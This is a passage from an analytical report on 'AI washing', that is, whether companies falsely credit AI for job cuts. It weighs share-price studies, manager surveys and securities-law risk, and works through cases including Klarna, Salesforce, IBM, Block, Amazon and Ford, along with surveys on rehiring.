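Opponents doubt that employers could supply accurate numbers. Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports one senator's objection that AI's effect on jobs is hard to establish, along with a proposed fine of $500 a day. The overstaffed company described earlier, which laid off 300 people when AI had replaced the work of 150, shows why the objection has merit. Its honest answer would be 150, but it could probably defend a higher or lower number, and an inspector would struggle to prove it wrong. Reports on unfilled posts would involve even more guesswork, since managers would have to estimate how many people the company would have hired without AI. Even so, imperfect answers to the same questions every year could reveal changes that press releases do not, provided employers answered in a fairly consistent way.

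Both houses passed the bill in June 2026, and it would take effect as soon as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. She had not signed it by early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) described legislators' efforts to speed her decision. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) warned that the fate of bills from that session might remain uncertain until the end of December.

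Under the proposed federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, companies and federal agencies would send reports to the Department of Labor for publication. Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither the House nor the Senate version had become law by early December, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

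## Why executives credit AI for job cuts

People who argue that AI washing is common start with motive. They say investors react better to job cuts when a company credits AI than when it admits to weak demand or past over-hiring, and that some executives credit AI because they know this. The evidence that executives believe this is stronger than the evidence that investors reward them for it.

Oxford Economics made this argument in a January 2026 briefing. According to Lichtenberg, its economists wrote that crediting AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to business failures, and that they suspected some firms of dressing up layoffs as good news. Their data covered whole economies, so it could not show firms' motives. One of their figures is also evidence against the argument. In the first eleven months of 2025, American employers attributed about 245,000 announced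 job cuts to market and economic conditions and about 55,000 to AI. It is odd that employers gave the unflattering reason for more than four times as many cuts if crediting AI was an easy way to please investors.

### How shares move after an announcement

Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, reports that a company's shares historically rose if it presented layoffs as a strategic restructuring and fell if it blamed declining sales or rising costs. Under that pattern, executives with declining sales would have an incentive to attribute layoffs to AI.

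In late 2025, analysts at Goldman Sachs matched recent layoff announcements with companies' earnings reports and share prices. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Their shares fell by 2 per cent on average, and shares in companies that cited restructuring fell further.

The analysts also found that capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster, and profits more slowly, at companies that had announced layoffs than at others in the same industries. Goldman argues that the shares fell because investors did not believe the companies' benign reasons and took the layoffs as a sign of trouble. But investors may also have been reacting to the weak profits, in which case the shares would have fallen whatever the companies said about the layoffs.

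Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied a longer period, collecting hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. Ma reports that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and that in more than half of the cases it was negative or close to zero. Shares may still have clearly risen at a large minority of companies, and an executive who remembers only those would overestimate the odds of a rise.

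CNBC tracked share prices for much longer after each announcement, covering 23 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that had tied layoffs to AI. Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026) reports that 13 were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May 2026, by about 25 per cent on average. That average excludes the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. If those ten had gained 32.5 per cent on average, the average change for all 23 would have been zero.

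CNBC's count is also a poor guide to what investors thought of the layoffs. Salesforce shares were down about 32 per cent, but the company had announced its cuts eight months earlier, and investors had since sold software shares because they feared AI would replace the products. A price change over a day or two is easier to connect to one piece of news, provided the company released no other news at the same time.

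Block's shares rose by about 26 per cent in after-hours trading, but the shareholder letter that announced the layoffs also reported its results for the year. The cut was unusually large, too. If each of the 4,000 or so departing employees cost $250,000 a year, Block would save $1 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its 2025 gross profit. Investors might welcome that saving whether the layoffs were due to AI or over-hiring.

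A company's shares can jump when it announces large job cuts, even if the cuts have little to do with AI. UPS shares rose 8 per cent on the day its chief executive announced 48,000 job cuts (Brady, 2026, *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?*). Scott Dylan, who runs an AI investment fund, told Quartz that a UPS cut of 30,000 jobs had nothing to do with AI and came from the company's break with Amazon, a major customer.

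### Whether the incentive survives a sceptical market

Executives can have a reason to credit AI for job cuts even if investors no longer reward AI layoffs on average. Once an executive has decided on a cut, the remaining choice is how to explain it, and crediting AI may hurt the share price less than another explanation would. Suppose the shares would fall 2 per cent if the company credits AI and 6 per cent if it admits that customers are leaving. Crediting AI then avoids a further fall of four percentage points.

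Goldman's finding that companies citing restructuring did worse is consistent with this, but those companies may already have been weaker. A fair test would compare similar companies that made similar cuts but gave different reasons.

Shares could also stay flat when the claim is true and investors believe it. Daniel Keum, who teaches management at Columbia Business School, points out that if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, the gains cancel out. Competition would then push prices down, and customers would get most of the savings. The near-zero average in Ma's study is therefore not proof that investors thought executives were lying.

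Some executives may accept poor average odds for a small chance of a jump like Block's, particularly if their shares have done badly for years. Others may be slow to notice that investors have changed their minds. Peter Cappelli of Wharton told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to lift their share price but never carried out. A few decades ago investors began to notice, and share prices stopped rising after such announcements. AI attributions may be losing their appeal to investors in the same way, and Goldman's result suggests this had begun by late 2025.

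### What managers say about their motives

Brady heard the most direct evidence of motive at a dinner for chief executives in New York. The guests were debating how to talk about job cuts, and one said, "I’d rather focus on AI than falling demand." The guest added that this would at least make the company look ahead of the curve. One anonymous remark shows that the motive exists but not how common it is.

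Executives also have reasons other than the share price to credit AI. Brady writes that tying job cuts to AI is a coded way of telling the remaining employees to learn to use it. Jason Schloetzer, a professor at Georgetown's business school, told Quartz that blaming AI makes an executive look like a visionary "instead of someone cleaning up their own mess", and that the claim is hard to disprove. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 604 chief executives, half believed that keeping their own job depended on getting AI right by 2026, according to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*.

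In December 2025, Resume.org, a company that helps people write résumés, surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers. Its press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026), reports that 59 per cent said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints.

This figure is weaker evidence of AI washing than it looks. Only 17 per cent said the statement described their company exactly, while the other 42 per cent said it did somewhat. The statement, as HR Dive quotes it, also refers to "saying the real reason is financial constraints", so managers couldn't agree that their company stressed AI without also agreeing that the real reason was money. A manager whose company had cut jobs partly because of AI and partly to save money would probably have answered "somewhat". That company may have misled people by emphasising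 AI, but it would not have invented the reason.

Hiring managers may also have had no part in writing the announcements, and "stakeholders" could mean employees or customers rather than shareholders. But the managers' other answers suggest that companies talk about AI more than they replace people with it. Only 9 per cent said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45 per cent said it had partly reduced the need for new hires and another 45 per cent reported little or no effect on staffing.

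Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan asked about what companies had done, not how they had explained it. Their December 2025 survey, which they described in Harvard Business Review, reached 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Work Forward quotes these results:

| What the organisation had done | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Made low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI | 39% |
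| Made large headcount reductions in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Made large headcount reductions because of actual AI implementation | 2% |

The 2 per cent in the last row covers only companies that made large reductions after implementing AI, as HRTech Cube's *Study* also makes clear. The table has no row for smaller cuts that followed use of AI, so the figure isn't the share of all companies where AI has replaced workers. The title of the Return on AI Institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), encourages this misreading. The thirty comes from dividing the 60 per cent of companies that made small or large anticipatory cuts by the 2 per cent that made large cuts after implementation. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of 21 to 2, or about ten to one.

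The answers add up to 91 per cent, which suggests that each executive could choose only one. If so, a company that had cut 5 per cent of its jobs because AI was doing the work, and another 20 per cent because it expected AI to do the work later, would probably be counted only under anticipatory cuts. Some of the 60 per cent may not have cut any jobs yet, since HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the institute's report as counting "actual or planned" reductions.

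The 60 per cent figure looks high next to other surveys. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy KPMG in which only 9 per cent of chief executives of large American companies planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, while 55 per cent expected to hire more. The institute also advises companies on getting value from AI, so it has some interest in finding that most of them are acting too soon.

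Even if the 60 per cent is accurate, it measures anticipatory cuts and not AI washing.

### How much AI washing the motive implies

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing where people are blaming AI for layoffs" they would have made anyway, but also "some real displacement", and that he did not know the exact percentage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). He has no special knowledge of other companies' staffing decisions. He also has an interest in both claims, because OpenAI gains if customers think its products can do people's work but suffers if the public blames it for mass layoffs.

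A modest amount of AI washing could make a large share of attributions false. Suppose 100 companies cut jobs, 20 of them because of AI. All 20 credit AI, and so do a quarter of the other 80. Half of the 40 attributions are then false, although 80 of the 100 companies told the truth. If only a tenth of the 80 falsely credited AI, 8 of the 28 attributions would be false, or 29 per cent. The false share depends heavily on how many cuts AI really causes, which the two sides dispute.

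Motive alone cannot show which claims that AI caused job cuts are false, because executives have the same reasons to make those claims when they are true. The company's technology and finances are more useful evidence. Dylan told Quartz that, according to Forrester's research, many companies announcing AI layoffs have no mature AI applications ready to do the work. If so, AI has not yet replaced the workers at those companies, but this would not show whether their executives are making excuses or sincerely expect the applications to arrive.

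Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab research centre, told Fortune that companies credit AI for job cuts to hide that their margins and revenue have shrunk because they failed to cope with cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions. Goldman's finding that profits grew more slowly at companies with layoffs fits her account, though a struggling company may also have more reason to automate.

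Executives sometimes move away from the AI explanation. Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce. After the first large round of cuts, he attributed them to "culture" and too many layers of management. An executive who cared only about sounding modern probably would not have changed his explanation this way.

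### Cuts based on a forecast

Executives have a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, which is that acting on a sound forecast is not deception. A company can cut jobs before the AI is ready without lying, just as it can build a factory before the orders arrive, provided it says that it is acting on a forecast. Whether the forecasts are sound is a separate question.

Forecasts of AI job cuts have so far tended to be too high. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* describes a mid-2025 survey in which 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year. In the 2026 survey, only 14 per cent reported that it had, yet 39 per cent expected a reduction over the next year.

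These figures are a reason to discount such forecasts, perhaps by half. They do not show that companies that cut jobs early were wrong, because many companies that expected to make cuts may have waited, found that AI was not ready and kept their staff. The latest forecast could also be more accurate than the last, since AI systems improved a great deal between the two surveys.

### Executives who play AI down

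Executives have changed how they explain job cuts at least once. Colvin (2025) wrote in November that big companies had come to consider it acceptable, and even virtuous, to talk openly about having smaller workforces. By August 2026, some executives were stressing that AI had not replaced anyone. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) quotes Etsy's chief executive as saying that 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI". Microsoft's chief people officer said that AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had eliminated, and the head of Patreon made a similar statement about a 20 per cent cut. All three added that AI was changing how their companies worked or the skills they needed.

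These statements may be true, but executives now have reasons to make them even if they are not. In a CBS News and YouGov poll that month, 61 per cent of American adults said AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts job-cut announcements, told Axios that a reputation for working hard to replace employees with software can "taint a company". Ma also found that employees' feelings about AI became much more negative after layoffs attributed to it.

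A company that really has replaced people with AI may therefore prefer to call the cuts a restructuring. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans who had lost their jobs in the previous two years. Employers had told 22 per cent of them that AI played a role, and another 31 per cent suspected it without being told. Their suspicion is weak evidence, since news stories about AI layoffs may have influenced them, but some had probably watched the software take over their tasks.

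This more cautious tone may be partly why Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts fell between August and October, though a lack of large announcements could explain the fall just as well.

### The legal risk of misleading investors

An executive who tells employees that AI is not replacing them but tells investors that it is may create evidence for a lawsuit. The main U.S. rule is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It prohibits false statements of material fact, and statements that mislead by omitting a material fact, in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Shareholders who sue must also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on the statement, and that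 it caused them a loss.

In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Those claims concerned their services, not layoffs, but a listed company could face a similar charge if it said AI had taken over the work of 1,000 people when it had no such system.

Most layoff announcements are harder to challenge. A statement that AI "lets us work in smaller teams" is too vague to disprove, and almost any large company can point to some use of AI. Since 1995, federal law has also protected listed companies from many private lawsuits over predictions, if they label them as forward-looking and attach meaningful warnings. Block's notice to the SEC includes such a warning, listing the expected benefits of AI tools among the uncertainties. The law does not protect claims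 about the present, such as that an AI system already answers half of all customer calls, and it does not stop the SEC from bringing a case.

The risk is greater when a company credits AI for layoffs to hide bad news. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not breach Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading omissions, but that half-truths can. A company that gives no reason for its layoffs may therefore be safer than one that credits AI while its executives know orders are collapsing. If the shares fell when the order figures came out, shareholders could argue that the AI explanation had kept the price too high.

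Shareholders suing over a false AI explanation for job cuts would find it harder to show that the explanation was important to investors if the shares hardly moved on the announcement. A false claim that sent the shares up by a quarter would put the company at much greater legal risk, so the law should deter executives most when AI washing would raise the share price most.

Schloetzer suggests that companies announce job cuts more candidly. A company cutting 500 jobs, for example, might attribute about 150 to automating specific back-office functions and the other 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. Investors can press for that kind of detail, but employees laid off on a false pretext cannot sue under Rule 10b-5, a securities fraud rule, unless they also bought or sold the company's shares. To challenge the layoff itself, they would have to rely on employment law or a union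 contract.

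## What happened after well-known announcements

Klarna, Salesforce, IBM, Block and Amazon all linked job cuts to AI, and enough time has passed for outsiders to compare some of their executives' statements with what happened. The best evidence that AI has replaced workers comes from customer service, where companies count the cases they resolve. The evidence is much weaker for company-wide cuts.

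### Klarna

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer service assistant built with OpenAI's technology. After one month, Klarna said the assistant was handling two-thirds of its service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. By November 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski was saying the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

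Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from 5,527 people in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* attributes the fall to attrition and a hiring freeze, with AI replacing people who left.

The 853 agents and the 2,620 lost jobs are largely separate groups. Klarna bought most of its customer support from outside contractors, so any agents the assistant replaced mostly worked for other companies and were not in Klarna's headcount. The jobs Klarna lost were mainly in its own offices, and there is much less evidence about how AI took over that work. Klarna had also laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, so it already wanted a smaller workforce before generative AI offered a way to get one.

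Klarna's accounts can be used to partly check the customer service claim. Klarna (2026) reported spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14 per cent from $51 million a year earlier. Over the same period, revenue grew 27 per cent, the value of purchases 18 per cent and the number of active customers 8 per cent. The cost per $1,000 of purchases therefore fell slightly, from about $1.64 to $1.58, but the cost per active customer rose from about 46 cents to 48 cents.

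These figures suggest that most of the saving came before 2025 and that Klarna has roughly maintained it since. The claimed saving of $60 million is plausible. If it is an annual figure, Klarna would be spending about a quarter more on service and operations without the assistant. But that category covers more than answering customers, so the spending figures can't confirm the claim.

In May 2025 Klarna changed its account of service quality. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. But Klarna kept the assistant, and six months later it claimed the assistant was doing more work than before.

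Klarna is a well-supported case of AI actually replacing human work on routine customer questions. The company named the task, the system was in use before the savings, and costs have grown more slowly than the business. The system did less well on quality, which a measure such as minutes per chat can easily miss.

The evidence that AI made Klarna's office staff more productive consists mostly of ratios. Payment Expert (2025) reports that revenue had grown 108 per cent since the third quarter of 2022 while operating expenses rose 2 per cent, and that revenue per employee had tripled. But a lender can increase its revenue by making more or larger loans, which may not require more staff even without AI. The smaller workforce also hasn't made Klarna reliably profitable. It earned $9 million in the second quarter of 2026, but Klarna (2026) reported a loss of $65 million on revenue of about $1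 billion for the third quarter.

### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in a podcast interview published around the start of September 2025 that he had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". Salesforce was using Agentforce, its own system of AI agents, to answer questions on its help site. Benioff said the agents and the human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with similar satisfaction scores.

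AI usually handles the easier questions, such as how to reset a password, so half of the conversations is probably less than half of the work. If AI handles half of the conversations, it may therefore account for only part of a 44 per cent reduction in staff. The rest may have come from falling demand, surplus staff or heavier workloads.

Salesforce also said it had moved hundreds of support employees into sales and other roles and stopped refilling some support posts, so cutting 4,000 support jobs did not necessarily put 4,000 people out of work.

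Leggett told the Financial Times, in the report carried by The Irish Times, that AI was already affecting customer service jobs, and gave Salesforce as an example. She also said boards were issuing "mandates" to automate "vast swathes" of this work. A company that follows such a mandate may set its target for job cuts before it knows what the system can do, which would make the cuts anticipatory.

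Salesforce was already using the system when Benioff spoke, and he named the task it did, so AI actually replacing staff is the most likely explanation for a good part of the reduction. The evidence is weaker than at Klarna because nearly all of it comes from Benioff, who also sells Agentforce to other companies. Claiming that it replaced 4,000 of his own staff helps him sell it. To check the claim, outsiders would need the cost of each resolved case, including the AI, and the number of customers who had to come back with the same problem.

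### IBM

In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or suspend hiring for back-office jobs, such as those in human resources. About 26,000 employees held jobs without direct customer contact, and he could see AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of those jobs, or about 7,800, within five years. Most of these were to be eliminated through attrition.

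Two years later Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources. IBM's AskHR assistant answered employees' routine questions and completed tasks such as preparing letters confirming employment. His claim is credible because the tasks are specific and repetitive, and IBM had been developing the system for years. But those jobs were under 3 per cent of the 7,800 in the five-year forecast, which had three years left to run, until 2028. Other back-office departments may also have lost jobs to automation.

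Krishna added that IBM's total employment had gone up because the savings had paid for more programmers and salespeople. But IBM's annual reports show that its workforce fell the previous year, from about 282,000 at the end of 2023 to about 270,000 at the end of 2024. He may have meant a different period or only some parts of the company. Either way, the fall of 12,000 is far larger than the couple of hundred job cuts he attributed to AI, so anyone who inferred AI's effect from IBM's headcount would have overestimated it many times over.

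In early 2026 IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people expected AI to do. IBM had redesigned those jobs so that junior staff spent less time on routine coding and more time with customers. This hiring does not show that the automation failed, because the jobs had changed and the new recruits probably do little of the work that AskHR took over.

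### Block

Block has published three sets of quarterly results since Jack Dorsey announced in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Dorsey later said on a podcast that Block's leaders decided how many jobs to cut by asking how few people they would need to keep the service running, then to satisfy regulators, and then to meet their commitments to investors and rebuild the company around AI (Fortune, 2026).

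That exercise would identify people whom AI had made unnecessary and, just as readily, people Block had never needed. There may have been many in the second group. In late 2023, when Block had 13,000 employees, Dorsey wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Less than three weeks before the AI announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10 per cent of the workforce could lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. If the 4,000 cuts included those jobs, they made up as much as a quarter of the total.

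Block's main evidence that AI was ready at the time was that the production code shipped per engineer had risen by more than 40 per cent since September (Payment Expert, 2026). If each engineer produces 1.4 times as much, a company can maintain the same output with about 29 per cent fewer engineers. Block cut over 40 per cent of its whole workforce, including many people who write no code. Even at face value, the gain was too small to explain the cut. The rest of the cut had to come from similar gains in other departments, surplus staff or improvements that managers expected later.

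Some of those improvements arrived. Block reported in its first-quarter shareholder letter that by mid-April each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to production code as in January. An internal tool called Builderbot was making 15 per cent of the changes almost by itself, with a person giving final approval. By June, AI was helping to write and review nearly all code changes, according to Dorsey's comments in Pulse 2.0.

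Part of the increase per engineer probably reflects the loss of engineers. If their number fell by 40 per cent, as the whole workforce did, total code changes rose by about 50 per cent, compared with 150 per cent per engineer. That would still be a large gain, provided the changes were as useful as before, but AI tools can produce many small changes that do little for customers.

Block's rate of incidents after a code change was more than 40 per cent lower in the first quarter than in the quarter before, and the company said that it kept falling after the layoffs. The company partly credited a broader effort on reliability, and smaller changes are also less likely to break anything. Still, if the remaining engineers had been rushing out poor code, the rate should have risen.

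The layoffs did not visibly slow Block's growth either. The table combines figures from Block, the trade news site Banking Dive, SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026) and Baller Alert.

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% |
| January to March 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% |
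| April to June 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% |
| July to September 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% |

Lending explains much of this growth. Block's consumer lending was 82 per cent higher in the first quarter than a year earlier and 40 per cent higher in the third. Losses on loans and other transactions rose 66 per cent in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). Block subtracts those losses after it calculates gross profit, so lending more raises its preferred ratio, gross profit per employee, even if more borrowers fail to repay.

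The same article attributes a 92 per cent rise in adjusted operating income, to $923 million, "almost entirely" to lending. That seems to overlook the layoffs, which Block expects will save $800 million to $900 million a year. This is a little over $200 million a quarter, or nearly half of the $442 million increase. At that rate Block would recover its $495 million in restructuring costs in about seven months. The savings would be the same whether AI had replaced the people who left or Block had never needed them.

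The cost of the AI is harder to find. Block's product development spending fell 11 per cent, to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). The Taiwanese news report treats lower spending alongside higher profit as a sign that AI is filling the gap left by the layoffs. But spending fell much less than headcount, which could also mean that most of the cuts were in other departments, or that Block now spends part of the savings on AI and higher pay.

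In November 2026 Block cut more jobs, in customer operations, risk operations and a team that handles learning and content. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, quotes a notice to staff that referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI. It did not say how many people were affected. These cuts look more like cases where AI had already taken over the work than many of the February cuts do, since the notice referred to routine tasks and Block had had eight more months to improve its tools. Severance for American employees started at seven weeks' pay, compared with 20 in February, though those who signed an agreement could also be paid for 90 days without working. Health cover fell from six months to three.

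Dorsey has since put more weight on a different explanation. *Jack Dorsey despidos* (December 2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, reported that he had explained the 4,000 job cuts by citing a chain of command that slowed the flow of information and a model with fewer bosses. This may be consistent with what he said in February, if AI now passes on information that managers used to collect. But if management layers were the main problem, a large share of the people who left should have been managers. A breakdown of the lost jobs by role would help show which explanation is better.

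Block probably made the February cut partly to correct over-hiring and partly because it expected AI to take over some engineering work. AI later probably justified much of the engineering cut. For the thousands of employees outside engineering, Block has published too little about output, quality and working hours to tell whether AI justified the cut.

### Amazon

Amazon has given several explanations for its cuts. It eliminated about 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Chief executive Andy Jassy had predicted a few months before the first round that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. Duarte (2025) notes in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* that senior vice president Beth Galetti gave advances in AI as one reason Amazon could operate with fewer people.

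Days after the first round of job cuts, Jassy blamed Amazon's culture and layers of management, and told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". Amazon gave New York State an economic reason for the cuts there.

These explanations could all be true of different jobs. But if Jassy's statement to investors was accurate, AI already doing employees' work cannot have been the main cause of the first round of cuts. Because he said "not right now", Amazon may still have removed managers partly because it expected AI to change how teams work.

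Amazon may also have cut jobs to help pay for data centres and other capital projects, on which it planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026. But as at Meta, the layoffs would cover little of the spending: if each of the 30,000 employees cost $250,000 a year, they would save $7.5 billion a year, less than 4 per cent of the planned total.

Amazon's total headcount is little help in choosing between these explanations. The company employs more than 1.5 million people, mostly in warehouses and delivery, so a busy season of warehouse hiring could hide the loss of 30,000 corporate jobs, about 2 per cent of the total. Revenue is not much help either, because it depends far more on shoppers and cloud customers than on the productivity of any one office team. Without figures on what the affected teams produced before and after the cuts, nobody outside Amazon can judge how much of their work AI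 now does.

### Procter & Gamble

Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030, so it is too early to look for results. The timetable suggests that many of these cuts are based on expected automation, because the company is very unlikely to have already installed everything it expects to use by then.

The company was also shrinking before this plan. In June 2025 it announced that it would cut up to 7,000 office jobs over two years, and said digital tools and automation would let smaller teams do broader jobs. A long-running restructuring is one of the signs of AI washing, but a company that was automating gradually would also restructure over years. The claim is easier to test in factories than in offices. If Procter & Gamble ships the same quantity of detergent in 2030 with a quarter fewer hours of labour, including contractors' hours, productivity will have risen.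 The company will still have to separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary machinery.

### Ford's veteran engineers

A company that hires people back may have found that AI could not do their work. Ford is the best-known example, though people often read too much into it. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Ford admitted that its automated quality systems had fallen short. Over the previous three years, it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers to look for likely failures before parts reached the factory floor. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough.

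Chief executive Jim Farley said the effect on warranty and recall costs was worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even at $250,000 each, 350 engineers would cost less than $90 million a year, so their experience appears to have been well worth the cost. A year earlier, Farley had predicted that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States.

Ford relied too heavily on automation and had to correct the mistake, but its case is not a clear example of a reversed AI layoff. Its statement does not show that it had dismissed these engineers because of AI. Ford promoted some who already worked there, and others may have retired or left for other jobs.

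### What the rehiring surveys measure

Several surveys suggest that reversals are common. SHL, which sells employers tests for job candidates, commissioned a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain in June and July 2026. In the results, published that October, 19.1 per cent of American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them to return. The combined figure for both countries was 16 per cent, which implies about 13 per cent in Britain.

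The American figure of 19.1 per cent can't be right if it refers to people who lost their jobs. The United States has more than 150 million workers, so that would be about 29 million people. At the 2025 rate of roughly 1.7 million a month, American employers would take 17 months to lay off or discharge that many people for all reasons combined. Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted only 214,218 announced cuts attributed to AI since 2023. The survey's margin of error, about five percentage points, is far too small to explain the difference.

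Some respondents may have been thinking of a lost project, a freelance contract or a move to another team. Others may have answered carelessly, as people in paid online panels sometimes do. The survey is more useful for learning what people would want before going back. Among those who said they had been asked, 51 per cent wanted a substantial pay rise and 42 per cent wanted written guarantees of job security. Only 8 per cent would refuse to return at all, but that is about 26 people.

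Surveys of employers give higher figures, though they measure different things. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed 300 American human resources managers in September 2025. Of the organisations that had cut jobs in expectation of savings from AI, 32 per cent had rehired staff. According to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*, the recruitment company Robert Half surveyed 2,000 hiring managers and found that about 29 per cent of companies had rehired for exactly the roles they had eliminated. Of the managers, 38 per cent said they had underestimated the need for people to check quality, and 35 per cent reported disappointing productivity gains.

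The figure commentators quote most often comes from Forrester's predictions for 2026, which said that 55 per cent of employers regretted laying off workers because of AI. Orgvue had already reported in April 2025 that 55 per cent of business leaders who had made AI-related redundancies admitted making wrong decisions about them. The two figures may well have the same origin, in which case they are not independent evidence. A manager who admits to a wrong decision might also mean that the company dismissed the wrong people or handled the process badly, even though the AI worked.

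Other widely repeated numbers are forecasts. Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI, often by hiring cheaper workers abroad. Gartner expects half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI to refill those jobs under new titles by 2027. In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20 per cent had reduced staff because of AI, so even if correct, the forecast would apply to a minority of companies.

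### Why these surveys cannot give a failure rate

The rate of failed cuts would be the share of jobs cut because of AI that companies later found they still needed. None of these surveys measures how many jobs were cut because of AI or how many of those were still needed. Employer surveys count companies, so a company that rehires one person counts as much as one that rehires a thousand. Suppose 100 companies each cut 100 jobs, and 30 of them later rehire five people each. The share of companies that rehired would be 30 per cent, but they would have restored only 150 of the 10,000 jobs, or 1.5 per cent.

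Rehiring figures can also understate how often AI performs badly. Instead of rehiring, a company may give the work to a contractor abroad, ask the remaining staff to work longer hours or let customers wait. The Visier data mentioned earlier also miss these responses, and they cover layoffs for every reason.

The surveys have further problems. SHL surveyed only people in work, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Managers who ordered a cut may be reluctant to call it a mistake, while their successors may be glad to. SHL, Orgvue and Robert Half also sell services to employers who worry about having cut the wrong jobs, so they have a reason to publicise high figures, though that doesn't make the figures false.

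Some reversals become public only because someone outside management presses the company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, withdrew 45 job cuts after a union challenged them. Where workers have no union or other representative, a company can refill the jobs under new titles without explaining why.

Even an accurate count of rehired workers would not show why companies rehired them. A company may rehire because its AI failed, because its business grew, or because it wants people for the harder cases that AI leaves behind. Most surveys of this kind would count Klarna as having rehired, yet its AI assistant was doing more work after the company began recruiting human agents again than before.

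## Whether firms that adopt AI produce more per worker

Klarna, Block and the other well-known cases are a poor guide to ordinary firms because they drew attention through their executives' striking claims. To study a wider range of firms, some economists ask thousands of executives how AI has affected output and jobs. Others compare the accounts of firms that use AI with those of similar firms that don't. For the years through 2025, both methods point to small effects on jobs and at most modest gains in output per worker.

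### What executives report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys everywhere except Australia, where a university did, which makes the answers more trustworthy than those of most business polls. Paid online panels of executives can attract many impostors, but members of the American and British panels are unpaid, and recruiters telephone new members to confirm their position.

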